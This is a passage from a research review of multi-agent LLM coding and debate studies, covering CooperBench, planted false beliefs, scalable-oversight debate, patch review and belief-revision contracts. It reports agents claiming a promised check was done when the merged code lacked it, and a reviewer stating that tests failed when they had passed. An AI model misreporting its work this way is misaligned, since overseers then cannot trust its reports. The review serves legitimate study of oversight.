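The full specification brought the score back to the level of a single agent, which got 88.3% from the same specification. The merging agent could have scored about as well by ignoring the two halves and writing the class afresh, so this result doesn't show that it reconciled them. When it had only names and inputs, it scored 52.7%, which is also close to the 55.8% that a single agent scored in the main experiment.

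The conflict warnings were also less informative than they looked. Of the 51 classes written from names and inputs alone, the software flagged 30, and 29 of those passed fewer than half their tests. But 43 of the 51 did that badly, so flagging classes at random would have been right 84% of the time.

Chacón Sartori's agents never talked, so the results show how much a pair loses without an exchange but can't show how much of that a debate would recover. The agents disagreed because of their instructions, so neither had evidence to offer the other. A message like "I'm storing the records in a list" might have prevented many of the clashes if the other agent had been willing to drop its instructions.

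### Pairs that could talk

In January 2026, Khatua and colleagues tested pairs of agents that could talk to each other. Their benchmark, CooperBench, takes its tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent gets the description of one feature and works on its own copy of the code. It can message its partner at any time but can't see the partner's description or changes. Software then merges the two sets of changes and runs the hidden tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes all of them. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict.

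The baseline is a single agent that gets both descriptions and writes both features, so it has all the evidence the pair has between them.

| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

In their summary, Khatua and colleagues report that the two best models succeed 25% of the time in pairs, about half as often as alone. The table uses their counts of solved tasks, which give slightly higher figures.

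Part of the drop could come from the overhead of dividing any job in two. But in the version of the study presented at a conference in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. Even when each agent could write its own feature alone, pairs of the best models failed about half the time.

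Letting the agents message each other made almost no difference to how often they succeeded. GPT-5 pairs succeeded 27.9% of the time with or without messages, and no other model's score changed by more than 1.4 points, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messaging. The messages reduced overlapping edits, and pairs that opened with a plan had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 51% for other pairs. But a pair can agree on who edits which lines and still write code that doesn't work together.

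In one case, two agents had to extend the same function in the template library Jinja. The function groups items by a property, such as users by city. The first agent had to add an option for case-sensitive grouping, off by default, and the second had to add an option for reversing the order. They exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, almost all about files and line numbers. The first agent mentioned that its option should be off by default, but the second later reported that it was on by default, and neither noticed the contradiction.

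This is close to A and B's situation, because one agent had evidence the other lacked about a shared function. Arguing might well have led them to the right answer, but they never found out that they disagreed.

Khatua and colleagues read through 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations about the partner | 42% | B announces the code it will add, and A writes its own part as if that code won't exist |
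| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises a check at lines 100 to 104 and reports it done, but the merged program doesn't contain it |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asks "Which approach would you prefer?" and gets no reply |

They suggest that the wrong expectations arise because training teaches models to distrust claims they can't check. That distrust would be sensible with strangers but a handicap when an agent can't see its partner's code. They didn't test this idea, and it doesn't fit well with the experiments on upstream messages, in which agents copied a teammate's wrong answer even though they had the right documents. The kind of message may matter, because an agent can copy an answer without further work, but to use a partner's plan it has to work out what the plan means for its own code.

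### Scores from newer models

Two sets of results from May 2026 use GPT-5.5. ProKil (2026), a report in *docs* for the benchmark's code repository, covers 50 of the tasks. CooperBench (2026), the project's results page, covers nearly all of them. Some pairs could also exchange code through Git, a program that tracks and merges changes. In other teams, a lead agent merged the work, and both agents shared a task list and a folder.

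| Arrangement | 50 tasks | Nearly all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 48% | 56% |
| Two agents, messages only | 26% | Not reported |
| Two agents, messages and Git | 56% | 51% |
| A lead and a member | 62% | 61% |

Pairs that coordinated only by message still did about half as well as one agent, although GPT-5.5 is a stronger model than GPT-5. Pairs with Git did better than one agent on the 50 tasks but worse on the full set. The 50-task result came from a single run and rests on a difference of four tasks, so the full-set result deserves more weight.

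In 72% of the failures among pairs that used Git, no test ran at all, usually because the changes didn't apply or the program wouldn't load, so no one could tell whether the features worked. ProKil includes an early trial in which two GPT-5.5 agents downloaded each other's code but neither merged it, and both features failed. After the developers rewrote the prompt to require merging, the same task passed 33 of its 34 tests. An agent in charge of merging therefore helps a team even if the agents have nothing to argue about.

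In September 2026, Du and colleagues reported results for Relic, a system in which two agents review each other's code, propose working rules for themselves and confirm one merged version before submitting it. On 47 tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, Relic solved 28, a single agent solved 26 and an ordinary pair solved 13. Relic made up the ordinary pair's shortfall, but its two-task lead is weak evidence that it does better than a single agent.

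Their headline figure for the whole benchmark, 79.1%, excludes the 183 tasks that failed their audit. Removing those tasks is reasonable in principle, but it helps Relic more than its rivals. Relic had solved fewer than 15% of the removed tasks for which it had a verdict, while the rival GPT-5.5 systems had solved more than a quarter. Before the removal, Relic scored 63.0%, one GPT-5.5 agent scored 56.8%, and the lead-and-member team scored 63.5%. The models also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of Relic's rules.

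### False beliefs planted in one coder

CooperBench gives agents different jobs, but not different beliefs about the same code. In *Investigating the Adaptive Robustness with Knowledge Conflicts in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to create different beliefs using HumanEval, a set of short Python problems with tests. Each team had a project manager, three coders and an agent that ran the code. All the agents used small versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 or InternLM, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

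To create what they call mild conflicts, Ju and colleagues replaced two of each team's three coders with different models, assuming that different models know slightly different things. The Llama team's success rate rose from 30.7% to 46.8%. They credit the diversity of knowledge, but one of the new coders was Qwen, whose own team scored 71.5%. Adding a much better programmer could explain the improvement without any conflict. The Qwen team got slightly worse when two of its coders were replaced with weaker ones.

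In task-critical conflicts, one coder was given a false belief about something in the reference solution. For instance, the coder might believe that Python removes duplicates with a function called distinct(), when the right one is set(). Two of the three methods for planting these beliefs altered the model's parameters, and the third used only its prompt.

| Team | No planted belief | One planted belief, range over the three methods |
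|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.7% | 28.9% to 31.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.5% | 71.0% to 71.7% |
| InternLM 7B | 5.0% | 3.5% to 5.4% |

The planted beliefs therefore did little damage. Ju and colleagues attribute this to self-repair, in which the team finds another way to write the function. In one problem, a coder believed that you add an item to a list with add() instead of append(), and in three of five attempts the Qwen team wrote code that needed neither.

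But the teams often had nothing to repair. Even without a planted belief, 62% of the Qwen team's programs and 78% of the InternLM team's avoided the function in question. Planting the belief raised those shares by only 1 to 6 points. Most of the resilience probably came from short Python problems having many solutions, not from how the agents handled a disagreement.

Planting ten false beliefs did more harm, but mainly when the researchers did it by altering the Llama coder's parameters. The team's rate of producing any code at all then fell from 99% to 62%. When the researchers put ten false beliefs in the prompt instead, the rate was 97%. The difference suggests that the editing damaged the model itself.

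With one planted false belief, the Llama team's success rate rose from 31.2% after one round of discussion to 45.1% after three. Without any planted belief, it rose by about as much, from 30.7% to 42.4%, so the extra rounds seem to have improved the code generally and not just corrected the false belief.

A belief like the one about distinct() is also unusually easy to refute, because a program that calls a missing function crashes. If B were wrong about what the newsletter's users want, the mistake could be much harder to expose, because either version of that function runs without an error.

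### The missing experiment

All three studies had agents with different starting points work on the same code, but none tested whether agents can settle a disagreement by comparing evidence.

| Study | What differed between the agents | Could they talk? | Did each have true evidence about the same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chacón Sartori | Orders to use lists or dictionaries | No | No |
| Khatua and colleagues | The feature each had to write | Yes | Rarely, as in the Jinja case |
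| Ju and colleagues | The model, or a false belief about Python | Yes | No |

In the first two studies, much of the loss came from choices the agents never compared or plans they failed to carry out. Unnoticed disagreements therefore seem to be a bigger problem for programming teams than bad arguments, but this may only reflect the tasks, which gave the agents few reasons to argue.

A direct test would give two agents different true evidence about one function, let them argue, and score the result with hidden tests. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this. One task could be the newsletter function, with A given the specification and B the complaint. Each agent would write its own version before the argument, so that researchers could count corrections and capitulations, and the pair would submit a joint version afterward. For comparison, a third agent would write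 a version with access to both documents.

The instructions would have to state which meaning of "correct" applies, or A could lose marks for being right about the specification. Which agent has the better evidence would also need to vary across tasks. If the customer complaint were always decisive, a pair that always believed complaints would get a perfect score without weighing the evidence. In some tasks, neither document should be enough on its own.

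Researchers would also have to check the tests against the evidence before scoring any agents. Du and colleagues rejected 28% of the CooperBench tasks in their audit, and the scores of the GPT-5.5 arrangements on the full benchmark differed by only 5 to 10 points. With that many faulty tests, researchers could easily mistake an agent that guessed the test author's habits for one that won the argument on the evidence.

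## What enables an agent to correct its partner

Without a direct test on code, the best guide to what an agent needs in order to correct another comes from studies of reviewers, judges and advisers. Four conditions seem to matter:

- The agent knows something its partner lacks.
- Someone can check the disputed claim.
- The partner does check it, instead of taking it on trust.
- Disagreeing doesn't cost the agent its reward.

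No study has tested all four together, and the support for them is uneven.

### Knowing something the partner lacks

Research on judged debate provides the most direct evidence on this condition, because experimenters can hide a text from the judge and see how much of it the debaters get across. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a science-fiction story that two debaters could read and the judge couldn't. One debater argued for the right answer to a question about the story and the other for a wrong one, and both could show the judge short quotations marked as genuine. When people filled all the roles, judges chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% in *consultancy*, where they questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debate was no better than consultancy.

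*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also hid the text from the judge and did find a benefit with language models as debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) then tested debate on nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and models of equal or lesser ability as judges. When the debaters had an article that the judges couldn't see, judges were more accurate with debate than alone, but no more accurate than when they were simply given the article. On tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

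These models are now old, but the pattern is consistent with the argument for sending evidence. Much of the benefit of debate came from passing parts of a document to someone who lacked it, and handing over the document worked at least as well.

An agent can also know more than its partner without having read any extra files. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical topics with no hidden text, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market. Judges chose between two statements, read a short debate and chose again. The researchers balanced the human judges so that about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

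| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. A single adviser didn't help people, whose accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

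These numbers don't fully support the study's title. GPT-5.2 did improve, and most of the models had little room to improve, since they started at 85% accuracy or higher. People started below 50%, and even after the debate they were less accurate than any of these models had been before it. The researchers tried to offset this difference by putting false beliefs in the models' prompts. Among judges with a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. But a model that sticks to a belief assigned in its prompt may just be following instructions, so this is weak evidence about how models revise their own beliefs.

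Debate therefore helped most where the judges knew least, except for Gemma-3-4B, which lost 25 points even though it had plenty to learn from a much stronger model. Half of what it read argued for the wrong answer, and it apparently couldn't tell which half. A knowledgeable partner is not enough if the listener can't separate good arguments from bad ones.

### Claims that someone can check

A listener that can't judge an argument may still be able to run a test. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, call a disputed requirement *groundable* if the reviewer has access to an independent check of whether it holds.

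One example comes from the web framework Django. An agent had to make a database lookup reject any value other than true or false. Its patch rejected everything "not in (True, False)", which looks right. But Python treats 1 as equal to True, so the patch still let 1 through. Running the line with the value 1 settles a question that two reviewers could argue about for a long time.

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues had six models review patches that GPT-5.4 had written for real problems in open-source Python projects. The main comparison used 90 patches that hidden tests had found faulty and 32 that they had found acceptable. The reviewers first worked from organised but unchecked notes about each patch and what it might have left out, and then from the results of the hidden tests.

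| Reviewer | Faults caught, unchecked notes | Good patches rejected, unchecked notes | Faults caught, test results | Good patches rejected, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

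When the reviewers had unchecked notes, those that caught more faults also rejected more good patches. Llama rejected good patches slightly more often than faulty ones. With test results, five of the six reviewers caught more faults and rejected fewer good patches, and the smallest model did better than some much larger ones.

However, the same tests had decided which patches counted as faulty, so the reviewers only had to read the result. Guo and colleagues present these scores as an upper limit, not as something a team could achieve in practice. In the wrongful rejections they examined in a separate set of patches, the reviewer wrote that the tests had failed when its evidence showed that they had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend letting software act on a clear test result, so that a small model doesn't have to interpret it.

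They also tried to do without the hidden tests. A model wrote a new test for each patch, and the system kept the test only if the original, unpatched code failed it. The system rejected a patch if it failed this test, changed nothing or introduced an obvious error, and accepted a patch that passed. It left the rest to Llama-3.1 8B, which could also abstain. On 121 patches, the system rejected 76% of the faulty ones but also 66% of the good ones. A third of its verdicts were wrong, whereas rejecting every patch would have been wrong only 26% of the time. Of the patches that passed their new test, 30% were acceptable, barely more than the 26% of all patches. Being able to check a claim in principle therefore doesn't help much without a good check.

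An agent that knows what a patch is missing can correct a partner that overlooked it. In 15 artificial cases, each made by deleting one branch from a correct patch, Llama caught 7% of the omissions by itself and all of them when a note named what was missing. GPT-4.1 went from 53% to 100%. But those notes were all true, and the false alarms came back when a model guessed what might be missing. Believing every specific objection is therefore no safer for a reviewer than believing every patch.

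### Checking instead of trusting

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked at whether judges check what a critic tells them. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed and gave reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. All three saw the same task, so the critic's only possible advantage was skill. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer argue alone.

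The score (macro-F1) averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so the judge can't score well by approving everything. The researchers also read a sample of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict, and counted how often it had worked something out for itself.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
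|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the top row shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the small changes in the bottom two rows could be noise. Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. Nearly all of the benefit came from its first message. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts in the three successful pairings unchanged. For agents working on code, this suggests that one independent review helps more than several rounds of argument.

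Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and if the judge treats its objection as a claim to verify. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judges checked less once they had a critique to summarise.

Because the two failed together, the study can't show that checking made a difference. The scores changed as they would have if every judge had simply copied the critic's verdict. Judges paired with a better critic improved, and those paired with an equal one stayed about the same. The judges in the successful pairings also finished within 3 points of the critic's own score. The transcripts suggest that these judges did check, but they also checked when there was no critic, and their models were more capable to begin with.

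There is better evidence that trusting a peer's answer is risky. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* found agents copying a wrong answer even though they had the right documents. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that when peers agreed with one another, they were more effective at misleading models that had been right than at correcting models that had been wrong. It recommends treating a peer's answer as a claim to check against the input, and running a check whenever answers conflict.

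People have a similar problem. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models persuaded unsure listeners equally well of true and false claims. False claims were less persuasive only when the listener was already confident of the truth. But confidence wasn't a reliable defence, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

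### When a check is worth its cost

Agents shouldn't verify everything, because checks take time and money, and some can't change what the agent does next. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents a benchmark of 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner. In each scenario, the model makes three decisions, such as whether to delegate a job, test the partner, help it or take over. The rules give every probability and cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly.

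In October 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 96.9% of scenarios. The other six models ranged from 56.5% for Qwen3.8 27B to 81.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Many of their mistakes were needless tests. In 32 scenarios where it was best not to start by testing the partner, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, 61 of the 108 needless tests would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have led to a better decision. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which skipped 8 of 42.

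An agent can also learn about a partner from ordinary work, if it divides the work so that it can see each partner's results. In one scenario, a model can book two travel advisers' routes or only one. Booking both costs slightly less at first, but the model then learns only that at least one route worked. Booking one shows whether that adviser was right, which lowers the expected total cost from 9.28 to 8.68. In 15 such scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol always chose the more informative option, Sonnet 5 did so once and Haiku 4.5 never did.

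A and B's pooled evidence leaves a 20% chance that half to even is the wrong rule. If shipping the wrong rule costs L, and asking the person in charge costs c and would give a conclusive answer, they should ask whenever 0.2 × L is greater than c. If fixing wrong invoices would cost 50 times as much as asking, they should ask. If the function is for a throwaway demonstration and a mistake would cost only twice as much as asking, they should use half to even, the more probable rule. The benchmark gave the models these costs, but real agents have to estimate them, so they will probably do worse.

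### Contracts that admit only evidence

A designer who doesn't trust a model to check can move the decision into software. Alqithami (2026), in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, proposes a system in which agents can write whatever they like to each other, but a program called a router keeps each agent's official probabilities. It works like this:

1. Before the discussion, the designer writes a contract for each agent. The contract lists which kinds of evidence permit which changes, in order of priority, and what to do when no rule applies.
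2. When a message arrives, the router extracts any evidence in it, such as the output of a tool or a quotation with its source.
3. The router checks that the evidence is genuine. A careful contract also requires it to be recent and to concern the current task.
4. If valid evidence satisfies a rule, the router applies that rule's change and records the evidence that justified it.
5. Otherwise the router applies a fallback, which must leave the same answer in first place and must not raise confidence in it.

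Suppose an agent is 60% sure that a news story is true, and a peer writes that everyone agrees it is false. The message contains no evidence, so the router applies the fallback. In Alqithami's example, this moves the probability a tenth of the way towards 50%:

0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.59.

The peer then sends a verified source that contradicts the story. The contract's rule for such evidence divides the odds by four, so the new probability is

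0.59 / (0.59 + 4 × 0.41) = 0.265,

and the agent now thinks the story is probably false.

The fallback guarantees that a group of agents can't talk one another into a confident mistake they didn't already hold. If no single message without evidence can change the leading answer or raise confidence in it, then no series of such messages can.

But an agent that repeats its opinion without evidence can still change which answer its partner favours once some evidence arrives. Suppose A is 75% sure of half up and then receives weak but valid evidence that favours half to even by 2 to 1. A should still favour half up, at 60%. If B first repeats its opinion ten times without evidence, the fallback lowers A's confidence in half up from 75% to 59%. The same evidence then makes A 58% sure of half to even. The designer can prevent this by choosing a fallback that leaves the probabilities unchanged,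 which the definition also permits.

The contract also blocks good advice that comes without evidence. Alqithami applied it to 3,000 questions that GPT-4o had answered alone and again after seeing peers' answers and reflecting. The model was right 72.4% of the time alone and 69.8% after the exchange. No evidence was available, so the contract restored the original answer every time. This prevented 327 changes from right to wrong and 249 from wrong to right. Such a contract discards any information a bare verdict carries about the evidence behind it.

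The guarantee also does not ensure that an accepted change is correct. A log can be genuine but come from the wrong version of the software. A partner can send only the genuine quotations that support its side. The program that determines what a document supports can also make mistakes.

This last problem showed up in a test of Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, on 200 scientific claims. Its accuracy was 49.0% alone and 61.5% when it also read retrieved passages, but fell to 33.5% when it read the passages along with three messages arguing against its first answer. The contract raised this to 53.0%, which wasn't significantly better than the 49.0% the model achieved alone. During calibration, the program that matched passages to claims had been right only about half the time when it gave a definite answer. The contract protected the model from the opposing messages, but this check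 was too unreliable for the model to get the full benefit of the passages.

### Being free to disagree

An agent that has found a mistake may still have a reason to keep quiet. The payoffs in the approve-or-check game show how a bonus for agreement can create such a reason, but they don't show how agents behave. Researchers don't yet seem to have varied the penalty for disagreement for the same pair of agents and counted the corrections.

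The closest research is on judged debate, where debaters are rewarded for disagreeing. Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for its answer, so moving the judge from 20% to 80% raised a debater's score from −2.3 to −0.3. This gives debaters as much reason to hide their own mistakes as to expose their opponent's. It also doesn't guarantee that the debater with the right answer argues well. In 46% of the judges' errors in human debates, that debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

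Kenton and colleagues had one debater defend the answer it would choose itself and required another to oppose it. Without the opponent, judges believed the first debater equally often whether it was right or wrong. Adding the opponent made them much better at noticing wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Compulsory opposition therefore has a drawback, as assigned dissent did in the hidden-profile tasks. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' study could agree with a solution it thought was right, which seems a better model for a partner.

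For a cooperating pair, Michael and colleagues' rule for the *judge* may be more useful than their rule for the debaters. The judge earned the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. Suppose A and B both earned this for their joint answer. If B kept quiet and they submitted A's 25% for half to even, their expected score, given all the evidence, would be

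0.8 × log₂(0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.75) = −1.68.

If B spoke up and the agents submitted 80%, B's expected score would be −0.72. B gains almost a full point by correcting A, much more than it would lose from another round. An objection without evidence would lower both agents' expected scores.

This rule works only if someone eventually finds out the right answer. Stating the rule in a prompt may not be enough, since a promised reward didn't help Wynn and colleagues' debating agents. Rewards probably matter more when developers use them to train a model than when a prompt describes them.

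### Settling the rounding rule

A and B can now show each other their evidence. A quotes the sentence about rounding from the specification and gives the version number. Only B can access the production logs, so it copies out the relevant entries with their dates and the software version. If the versions differ, A and B will see this before either changes its mind.

Each agent then works out, without seeing the other's answer, an amount on which the two rules give different results. For 12.5 cents, half up gives 13 and half to even gives 12, whereas both rules round 3.5 cents to 4. The amount should also be one that the computer can store exactly, such as 0.125 dollars. Many programs store 1.005 dollars as slightly less than that, so both rules would round it down to 1.00 and the test wouldn't distinguish them. If the agents expect different results from the same rule, they have found a misunderstanding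 that more argument about the specification might never have uncovered.

B can now search the logs for a charge of exactly 12.5 cents before rounding. If the customer paid 12 cents, the invoice fits rounding half to even but not rounding half up. A can check the log entry B copied against the rule, so it doesn't have to accept B's summary.

The test shows only what production did, so it can't settle what the new function should do. If the specification clearly requires 13 and the logs show 12, the agents have no factual disagreement left and no further test to run. They need to ask whoever is in charge of billing which source takes priority. Until they get a reply, they should report half-to-even rounding as 80% likely and attach both sources.

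The reply may overturn the 80% figure, which depends on the logs being evidence of the correct rule. If the company wants new invoices to match old ones, rounding half to even is right. If the specification takes priority and is up to date, rounding half up is right, and the log entries show which customers paid the wrong amount.
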